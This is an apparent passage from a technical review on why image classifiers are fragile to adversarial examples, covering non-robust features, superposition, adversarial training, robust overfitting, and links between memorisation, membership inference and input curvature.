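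Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still stable after a single pass through the data, so the instability came from fitting the wrong labels.

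Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that fixing other faults would not make a network stable as long as it relied on useful but non-robust features, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw the failure to transfer as further evidence that transfer comes from shared features.

The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature poses a harder problem. Nakkiran pointed out that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all real data. The twin is the original feature plus a term that is zero on every real image but changes steeply just beside it. It meets the definition, although the part that an attacker exploits carries no information about the class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such twins can't explain the experiment with the next class. The attack would reverse only the useless part,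 so the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition does, that the part an attacker exploits can itself help predict the class.

### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks exploit patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of a single network, which they call bugs. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They then measured how far an adversarial change moved the average output of those four, divided by the usual difference in that output between real images of the original and target classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as they would to an image of the target class, and a value near 0 means their output barely changes.

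With a limit of one grey level out of 255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three grey levels, 15% at five and 0.2% at eight. Bugs therefore seem to lie closer to the images, but ordinary attacks mostly reverse real patterns once the limit is large enough to allow it. These figures assume that changes which also affect other networks exploit patterns in the data. If networks of one design tend to share quirks, the method will count those quirks as features.

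Crawford and colleagues found a similar division with a different test, in which they applied small random crops, rotations and colour shifts to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with changes limited to 16 grey levels, kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's restriction returned to the correct label 86% of the time.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It cut the share of scores below 0.1 at one grey level from 64% to 28%, but the average size of the change needed to reverse a real pattern stayed at 0.38 in Euclidean norm, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

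### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They built datasets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match different crops of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images.

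On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13, although the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 when training used labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks with different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

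These results show limits on how widely the features are useful, but not that the features are unreal. In the non-robust datasets, each image's visible content is unrelated to its label. A method that fills in hidden patches will mostly learn that visible content, because its training doesn't reward learning faint patterns, so a classifier built on top of it will have little information that predicts the label. A low score may therefore mean only that the network didn't learn the pattern. When networks are trained with labels, the same patterns let them identify photographs outside the training set, which an accidental pattern in one training sample would not do.

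Real patterns in the data can still mislead a network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The other explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. It uses "feature" in a different sense from the one above, to mean a property, such as "has fur", that the network stores as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with *m* outputs has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more than *m* features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so only a few interfere at any time.

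Let **v**ᵢ be the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, and let *a*ᵢ be the strength of that feature in the input. The layer's output is the sum of all *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. To read feature *j*, the network projects this sum onto **v**ⱼ, which gives

$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

The last term is the interference from other features.

The best way to fit three features into two dimensions is to point them 120 degrees apart. The overlap **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ between any two of them is then −0.5, so raising one feature by 0.2 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.1. Suppose the network reports a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. An input with feature 1 at 0.8 and the others at zero gives readings of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so the network correctly reports only feature 1. If an attacker raises features 2 and 3 to 0.35 each, the reading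 for feature 1 drops to 0.8 − 0.175 − 0.175 = 0.45. The network now reports no features, even though the attacker did not change feature 1. If the three directions were at right angles, the reading would have stayed at 0.8.

If *k* features are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, a change of a given size to all of them can move one reading √(*k*/*m*) times as far as it could without overlap. The attacker gains little with three features in two dimensions, where this factor is 1.2, but it rises to 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions and 10 for 100,000 in 1,000. The small effects add up as the pixels' effects do in a linear classifier.

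### Changing the amount of overlap

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them. They changed the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appears, because models store more features when each one is rare. Among 30 models, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. They then changed robustness by training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features than ordinary models when features were equally rare, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

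The evidence from a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, is less direct. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Layer outputs from adversarially trained versions of the network were easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in this network, so they could not test whether it causes the network's fragility. Adversarial training might make a network more stable and its layer outputs easier to rebuild for some other reason.

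Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. The inputs are divided into groups, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. A linear network has to represent the *k* classes in *m* dimensions before choosing one. They calculated the most harmful change from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the changes that a gradient search found. The cosine similarity between the calculated and found changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

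This task also gives a different explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data may share weaknesses because the data lead them to store features in the same arrangement. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data linked classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

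In experiments on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

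These correlations show that overlap affects what an attack does to the other classes, but not that overlap makes the attack possible. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool even though their last layer has more than enough dimensions for ten classes. If superposition explains this, it must occur mostly in earlier layers, where it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not necessary.

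They also found that overlap can arise without a narrow layer. As they strengthened the penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A weight penalty can therefore remove leftover starting weights, which should help stability, but it can also crowd the classes together, which may harm it.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

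Patterns in the data and the way a network stores them can each make it vulnerable without the other. The classifier with two measurements has a separate dimension for each, so they don't overlap, but it is still fragile because one measurement is faint. In the task with group totals, attacks succeeded only when the network had to compress the classes.

The training experiment with wrong labels doesn't settle which cause matters more in real networks. Gorton and Lewis can account for it too, since an attack that works through interference activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves. A better test would keep the data the same and give every feature its own direction. If the network became stable, overlap was the cause, but if it stayed fragile, the faint patterns were enough to make it so. The test would require a way to control superposition in a full-sized network.

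The two causes may also work together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave Gorton and Lewis's small model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. Superposition fell because the model had fewer features to store. This is a plausible link between the accounts, but the setup nearly guaranteed the result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input, which by a rough calculation is several times the size of a weak feature. The model also only reconstructs its input and doesn't classify it.

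Neither cause requires the network to have memorised the image it gets wrong. A faint pattern that identifies new photographs must recur in many training images, so leaving one out would hardly change what the network learns. How features overlap depends on how many there are and which tend to occur together, and no single image affects either much. A training image with a memorisation score near zero can therefore still lie very close to an error, as can a test image.

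## What happens when a model is trained to be stable around its training points?

In adversarial training, a network is trained to give the right label everywhere within ε of each training point, not just at the point itself as in ordinary training. Large networks can do this almost perfectly on their training images, but much of the stability does not extend to new images.

### A minimum over parameters of a maximum over changes

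Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem. For *n* training examples and parameters θ, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|r_i\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x_i + r_i,\; y_i)$$

The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, while the outer minimum represents a trainer choosing parameters to keep that worst loss low. If the worst loss at an example is low enough, no allowed change can alter the label the model predicts for it.

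For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 grey levels out of 255 in the maximum norm, and one round of training went as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on every pixel value, and move each value 2 grey levels in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than 8 levels from the original, bring it back to 8. Do this seven times.
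3. Keep the altered images fixed, and adjust the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.

The search in the first two steps is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts again each time an image comes up, because the network has changed since the last time. A round uses seven gradient calculations for the search and one for the update, so it takes about eight times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

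The third step treats the worst change as fixed, even though that change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

A network can only learn to resist the changes that the search finds. To check how well PGD searches, Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with almost the same loss, so a much more harmful change would be hard to find with gradients. Networks trained with a weaker search, the one-step fast gradient sign method, and a large budget learned to resist the changes that method produced but were not stable against PGD.

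Small networks can fail completely, because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each training point. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained MNIST networks of increasing size. Even at eight times the starting size, the network gave every digit the same label, so it was perfectly stable but almost useless as a classifier. At twelve times the starting size, it classified 99.3% of the training images correctly under attack.

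### Stable on the training set, fragile elsewhere

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. It would equal 100% minus adversarial error if the attack always found an error when one existed. Real attacks miss some errors, so measured robust accuracy tends to be too high.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that reached 98.8% test accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training, and only 45.8% under attack.

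The CIFAR-10 network did not fail for lack of capacity. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a similar network could fit the entire CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. Li and Li found that robust training accuracy rose with width, from 64% for the narrowest network to 80% at twice that width, 97% at five times and 99.6% at ten times.

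Schmidt and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data that stability requires. In their main example, the inputs of two classes scatter around opposite points. Suppose each input has 10,000 values. In the "plus" class, each value averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner who has seen one "plus" example can use it as a template, multiplying it with a new input value by value, adding up the products, and answering "plus" if the total is positive.

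For new "plus" inputs, this total averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the template misclassifies only about one input in 20,000. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can move the total by about 20,300, which is enough to make the template misclassify nearly every input. This happens because the template includes the noise from the single example it was built from. The effects of that noise mostly cancel on new inputs, but an attacker can choose changes that make them add up.

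If the learner instead averages 25 examples, the noise in the template falls from 5 to 1. The same attack moves the total by only about 5,800, and almost no input fails. Both templates would pass an ordinary accuracy test, though only the averaged one is stable.

In this model, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and his co-authors proved that, for a fixed small budget, 99% robust accuracy requires on the order of √*d* examples, and that no learning method can reach it with far fewer. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of the "plus" centre from the training data, then subtracts it from "plus" inputs and adds it to "minus" inputs. To anyone who knows only the training data, the two classes then look the same. Because the change depends on the data and not on the classifier, it also transfers between models.

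The number of extra training examples needed for stability depends on the kind of data. If every value is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, so a single example is enough again. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of training images needed to make an MNIST network stable. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

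### Training for longer makes new images less stable

With ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or stays level after a network has fitted its training set. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked soon after they first lowered the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) halfway through training. It then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives test accuracies at the best point and at the end of training.

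| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Ordinary accuracy, at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8%, 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1%, 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7%, 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0%, 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by about seven or eight points, so someone tracking only ordinary test accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and varied a lot towards the end.

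Larger networks had higher robust accuracy on test images, but they overfitted too. A CIFAR-10 network twice as wide as the one in the table peaked at 58.2% and ended at 51.2%. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images did no better than stopping training early. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled gave a clear improvement. This raised the best robust accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%, which fits the argument that stability requires more data.

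Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the labels. In adversarial training, the network is trained to assign full confidence to the original label even for the worst version of a hard image, such as a cat that already looks like a dog. It can do this only by learning the image individually. They found that robust overfitting disappeared when the allowed perturbations were small. They also trained two networks from different random starts and found that the same training images were hard for both, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

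The stronger evidence is that relaxing the demand helped. Dong and colleagues added a penalty that kept each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that image, which keeps the network from becoming too confident about hard cases. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 41.8% to 49.6%, measured with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks.

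### Stability one example at a time

How can a network be stable around nearly every training image and unstable around half of the new ones? Li and Li describe a classifier that does this by construction. It starts from an ordinary, accurate but fragile classifier *g*, and overrides it near the training examples:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of training example } x_i \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

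If examples from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the boxes or balls around them do not overlap, so the classifier is right everywhere within ε of every training example. New photographs will hardly ever fall inside these regions, so on them the classifier is as accurate as *g* and just as fragile.

A ReLU network can approximate this rule with about *n* × *d* more parameters than *g* needs, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a worst case that Li and Li constructed, a network that is also stable around new inputs needs exponentially many parameters in *d*. They suggest that this difference in size may lead adversarial training towards the smaller network.

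They also proved that training can lead to this outcome. In their simplified data, each input has one patch with a signal that identifies the class, and other patches with random noise. A network with one hidden layer first learns part of the signal. The attack can remove nearly all of the signal from the training examples, so learning from it soon stalls. The network then lowers its loss by learning the particular noise in each example, which the attack doesn't change.

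In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new inputs, while ordinary accuracy on new inputs was 98.5%. This case is extreme because the attack budget was as large as the signal, so an attacker could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have been reliably right on new inputs under attack. For photographs, where stable classification seems possible, the proof shows a way training could go wrong but not how much of the gap it causes.

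An experiment with random labels shows that a network can be stable around its training points without having learned anything general. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and adversarially trained a network on them. Training failed to converge with the standard method, but with a variant called TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, both unaltered and under attack.

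TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a second loss that measures how far the prediction changes under the worst perturbation. The network therefore learned the random labels first and then extended each one to the region around its image. The standard method requires the network to do both at once, which made the training updates erratic. When the researchers started with the ordinary loss and gradually switched to the worst-case loss, the standard method also succeeded.

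The random labels contain no pattern that could help with new images, so the network must have memorised them. Yet its answers would almost always stay the same if someone made small changes to its training images. Under the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis, this stability would be evidence that the network had learned an underlying pattern. So stability around training examples doesn't prove that a network has learned a general pattern, at least when it was trained to be stable. Stability around new examples is much better evidence, because training can't have fitted each of them separately.

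### Which examples do stable networks leave out?

Adversarially trained networks do not always fit all their training data. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, but a network adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

The network was very selective in what it left out, but it did not ignore label noise in general. Randomly labelling 15 per cent of MNIST affects about 9,000 images, and roughly nine in ten of those labels would be wrong. The network must have fitted most of these wrong labels.

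Sanyal and his co-authors also show naturally mislabelled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adversarially trained networks failed to fit. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers found these images by looking through the networks' training errors by hand, and that search would have missed any mislabelled images the networks did fit.

An unusual image with the right label can be hard to tell from an ordinary image with the wrong label, because in both cases the label differs from the one you would predict from the rest of the data. In a small two-dimensional task, the data were scattered over circles of different sizes, each with a single label. The ordinary network classified every circle correctly, but its decision boundary passed close to many of them. The adversarially trained network kept its boundary well away from the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones.

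Similarly, on the photographs in CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified had higher memorisation scores than average, using scores from Feldman and Zhang's experiments with ordinary networks. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of very similar images, one training and one test, that the adversarially trained network got wrong and the ordinary network got right. Failing to fit an unusual training image can therefore reduce accuracy on test images that resemble it.

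The table shows how errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images increased with the budget in training. The budgets are in the Euclidean norm.

| Budget in training | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 14.0% |

Both error rates rose by about 14 percentage points, as we would expect if the unfitted training images were the cause. But a larger budget may also stop the network from using faint patterns that help with ordinary images, and we can't tell the two causes apart using these figures.

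Some adversarially trained networks fail to fit unusual examples while others fit almost the whole training set under attack, probably because they differ in size, perturbation budget and length of training. Rice and colleagues found that, at every width they tried, the network made more errors on attacked training images when its robust test accuracy was highest than it did at the end of training. Early stopping therefore keeps a network that has not yet fitted its hardest examples.

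### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models, had a test accuracy of 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255. About a quarter of test images therefore still had a wrongly classified version within 8 grey levels. The ordinary accuracy is now close to the 95% that ordinary training gave the networks in earlier experiments, so the cost of stability has shrunk considerably since 2017. (The best ordinary networks do better than 95%, but *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that comparisons with the highest scores mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture.)

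The top network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Its training used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' argument about data, though the network is also very large.

More data and larger networks may not close the gap. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with both but levels off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors are on altered images that also fool people and whose original labels may no longer be right. The paper reports that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet too, and that better synthetic images make adversarial training more efficient.

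Models that describe images in words can also be fragile. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attacked three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with four to seven billion parameters each. They asked each model what 100 ImageNet photographs showed, then searched for changes to the photographs that would move its answers as far as possible from the originals. They tried limits from 0.002 to 0.005 on the change to each pixel value, or about 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels. At the lowest limit the answers kept roughly the same meaning, but they moved further from the originals as the limit rose. Qwen2.5-VL's answers changed the most.

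These scores measure how far an answer moved from the model's own earlier answer, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the new description is wrong. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so saving the altered pictures would disturb changes this small. The attack also requires the model's parameters, which companies keep secret for most of the strongest models. Those models are much larger than the three in the study and may be more or less fragile.

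## Are memorised examples more or less stable than others?

Ordinary networks tend to be more stable around the examples they trained on than around new ones. Researchers who study whether a model reveals its training data therefore take stability as a sign that the model has seen an example. Among the training examples, however, those with high memorisation scores seem to be less stable than the rest, and people who treat fragility as a sign of memorisation rely on this comparison.

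### Training members and unseen examples

Merely revealing that a person's record was in a model's training data can harm that person. If a model was trained only on the records of cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person had cancer. Early membership inference tests used the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) asked whether the predicted labels alone reveal as much, and used the labels' stability under small changes to the input as a stand-in for confidence.

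Their reasoning starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. It computes a score, *w* · *x* + *b*, and turns it into a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. For an input in the positive class, the distance to the boundary is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{1}{\|w\|_2}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the norm of *w* is 2, an input classified with 90% confidence is 1.1 from the boundary, and one classified with 99% confidence is 2.3 from it. The norm is the same for every input, so inputs with higher confidence are always further from the boundary. Training raises the model's confidence in the recorded labels of its training examples, which should leave them further from the boundary than unseen examples. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the same of deep networks because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that these are nearly linear close to the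 data.

In a deep network, though, the slope of the score varies across the input space. An example's distance to the decision boundary is roughly the correct label's lead over the other labels divided by the slope of that lead, so a confidently classified example can still be close to the boundary if the slope around it is steep.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. An image's distance to the decision boundary predicted whether it was in the training set at least about as well as the network's confidence did. All the membership tests became less accurate as the training set grew, because the gap between training and test accuracy shrank.

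Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed a similar test and reported the distances. For a network trained on only 100 CIFAR-10 images, the change needed to alter a prediction had an average Euclidean norm of 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for unseen ones. They also calculated certified radii, which are distances within which a noise-averaged version of the network provably keeps its prediction. These radii don't depend on how well a search performs. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10.

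| Training images | Average radius, training members | Average radius, unseen images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.091 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.119 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.187 | 0.145 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.139 | 0.120 | 1.2 |

Across four datasets, training examples had a larger average radius than unseen examples in 23 of 24 networks. Most of the differences are modest, and even the largest training set in the table is a small fraction of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The difference can be too small to notice when training and test accuracy are closer. The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues, which had no training error and about 2% test error, were about as fragile around training images as around test images.

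### How much of the difference comes from mistakes?

Both studies assign a distance of zero to any image that the network already misclassifies. Overfitted networks misclassify many unseen images but hardly any training images, so this convention alone produces a large difference in average distance between the two groups.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their results with a very simple test, which guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the model gets it right. With equal numbers of members and unseen examples, the accuracy of this test is

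$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

For a network trained on 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, the simple test was right 83.5% of the time, and using the distance to the decision boundary raised this only to 88.0%. For a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the figures were 53.2% and 57.8%. So on CIFAR-100, most of the success came from the network's mistakes on unseen images.

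The same correction shrinks Li and Zhang's tenfold difference. On their 100-image network, the simple test scored 0.815, which implies a gap of 63 percentage points between training and test accuracy. If the network fitted all its training images, it classified about 37% of unseen images correctly, and the average distance from those images to the boundary was about 0.11/0.37 = 0.30. Training images were still, on average, more than three times as far from the boundary as the correctly classified unseen images.

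The difference in boundary distance between members and unseen images may be smaller in less overfitted networks. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) compared only images that the network classified correctly. Among these, members and unseen images had similar distances, and most earlier distance tests could not distinguish them. Many members were closer to the boundary than some unseen images, especially in networks that generalised well. Xu also found that a standard search came close to the smallest adversarial change for only about half of the images, so some of the measured distances are too large.

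How stable memorised examples are also depends on the kind of change made to the input. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, with and without shifted copies. Adding copies shifted by up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%. It also made an image's distance to the decision boundary a weaker sign that the image had been in the training set, but made stability under shifts a stronger one, because the network had learned to recognise shifted versions of its training images.

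### Which training examples do networks memorise?

To compare training examples, researchers need memorisation scores, which measure how much more likely a model is to classify an example correctly if that example was in its training data. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100. About 2,800 of them trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second classify the image correctly, its score is 0.75. Their error bound implies that such an estimate is typically off by at most about 0.035.

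More than a third of the CIFAR-100 training images (18,099 of 50,000) scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those with scores near one were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Many of the unusual images helped networks classify test images correctly. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image scored at least 0.25 for memorisation and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The two images usually looked alike. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%.

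An image's memorisation score can change with the number of classes the network learns. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) computed scores for the first ten classes of CIFAR-100. The scores were lower when a network learned only those ten classes than when it learned all 100. They also found a moderate correlation between an image's score and how late in training the network settled on its correct label.

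### Sharp curvature around memorised examples

The curvature of the loss at an input is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. Where curvature is high, the loss can become steep within a short distance. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) proposed curvature as a substitute for memorisation scores that requires less computation, since measuring it takes one network instead of thousands. They moved every pixel up or down by 0.001 at random, recorded how much the gradient changed, and averaged the result over ten such moves and over all of training.

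They compared the curvatures with Feldman and Zhang's scores using cosine similarity, which was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. These figures are weak evidence of a match, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The similarity rose to 0.90 for the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, but this is also weak evidence of a closer match, since the scores in that group vary little.

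An experiment with wrong labels gives stronger evidence. Garg and colleagues changed the labels of 1% of the training images before training networks. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen image with its original label practically always on MNIST, 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100. When they changed 10% of the labels, the figures were 99.9%, 93% and 84%.

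In a network trained without a penalty on large weights, Garg and colleagues also found that 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. Memorised examples like these can have small margins because a network that fits two nearly identical images with different labels must place its boundary between them, so each image is closer to the boundary than to the other image.

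In general, though, curvature is only an indirect measure of the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the curvature of the loss in the direction of the boundary is

$$(\text{slope of the score})^2 \times q(1-q)$$

A steeper slope at the same confidence, or a lower confidence at the same slope, means both a higher curvature and a closer boundary. But the curvature can also change while the distance to the boundary stays the same. Suppose the slope is 1 and the confidence is 99%, so that the boundary is 4.6 away and the curvature is 0.0099. Doubling all the weights leaves the boundary where it was, but raises the confidence to 99.99% and lowers the curvature to about 0.0004.

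On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the loss at training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. Garg and colleagues explain that by then the network had already put the training images on the correct side of the decision boundary and was lowering its loss by becoming more confident. In a small two-dimensional example, the boundary hardly moved during this phase.

In their measurements, curvature at test images kept rising while curvature at training images fell, as we would expect if training images end up more stable than unseen ones. Yet the 5,000 most memorised training images had a higher average curvature than the training set as a whole at every stage.

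Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, derived a bound that connects the two quantities:

$$\text{memorisation score} \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\,\big(\text{expected curvature at the example in a model trained without it}\big) + c$$

Here *L* is the largest possible loss, and *c* is the same for every example. The bound uses the curvature at an example for a model that was not trained on it. If *c* is small, an example with a high memorisation score must therefore have had high curvature before the model trained on it.

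For real datasets, however, *c* is probably far too large for the bound to rule anything out. One part of *c* is about four times the number of training examples, multiplied by the allowed gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, and divided by *L*. With 50,000 examples and a gap of only 0.1% of *L*, this part alone is 200, while a memorisation score can't exceed 1.

The case for a link therefore rests on the experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks and 100 of their ImageNet networks. They sorted the training images into 50 groups by memorisation score and plotted the highest curvature in each group. The trend was nearly linear on both datasets, except at the extremes. Plotting only the highest values doesn't show how well curvature predicts an individual image's score.

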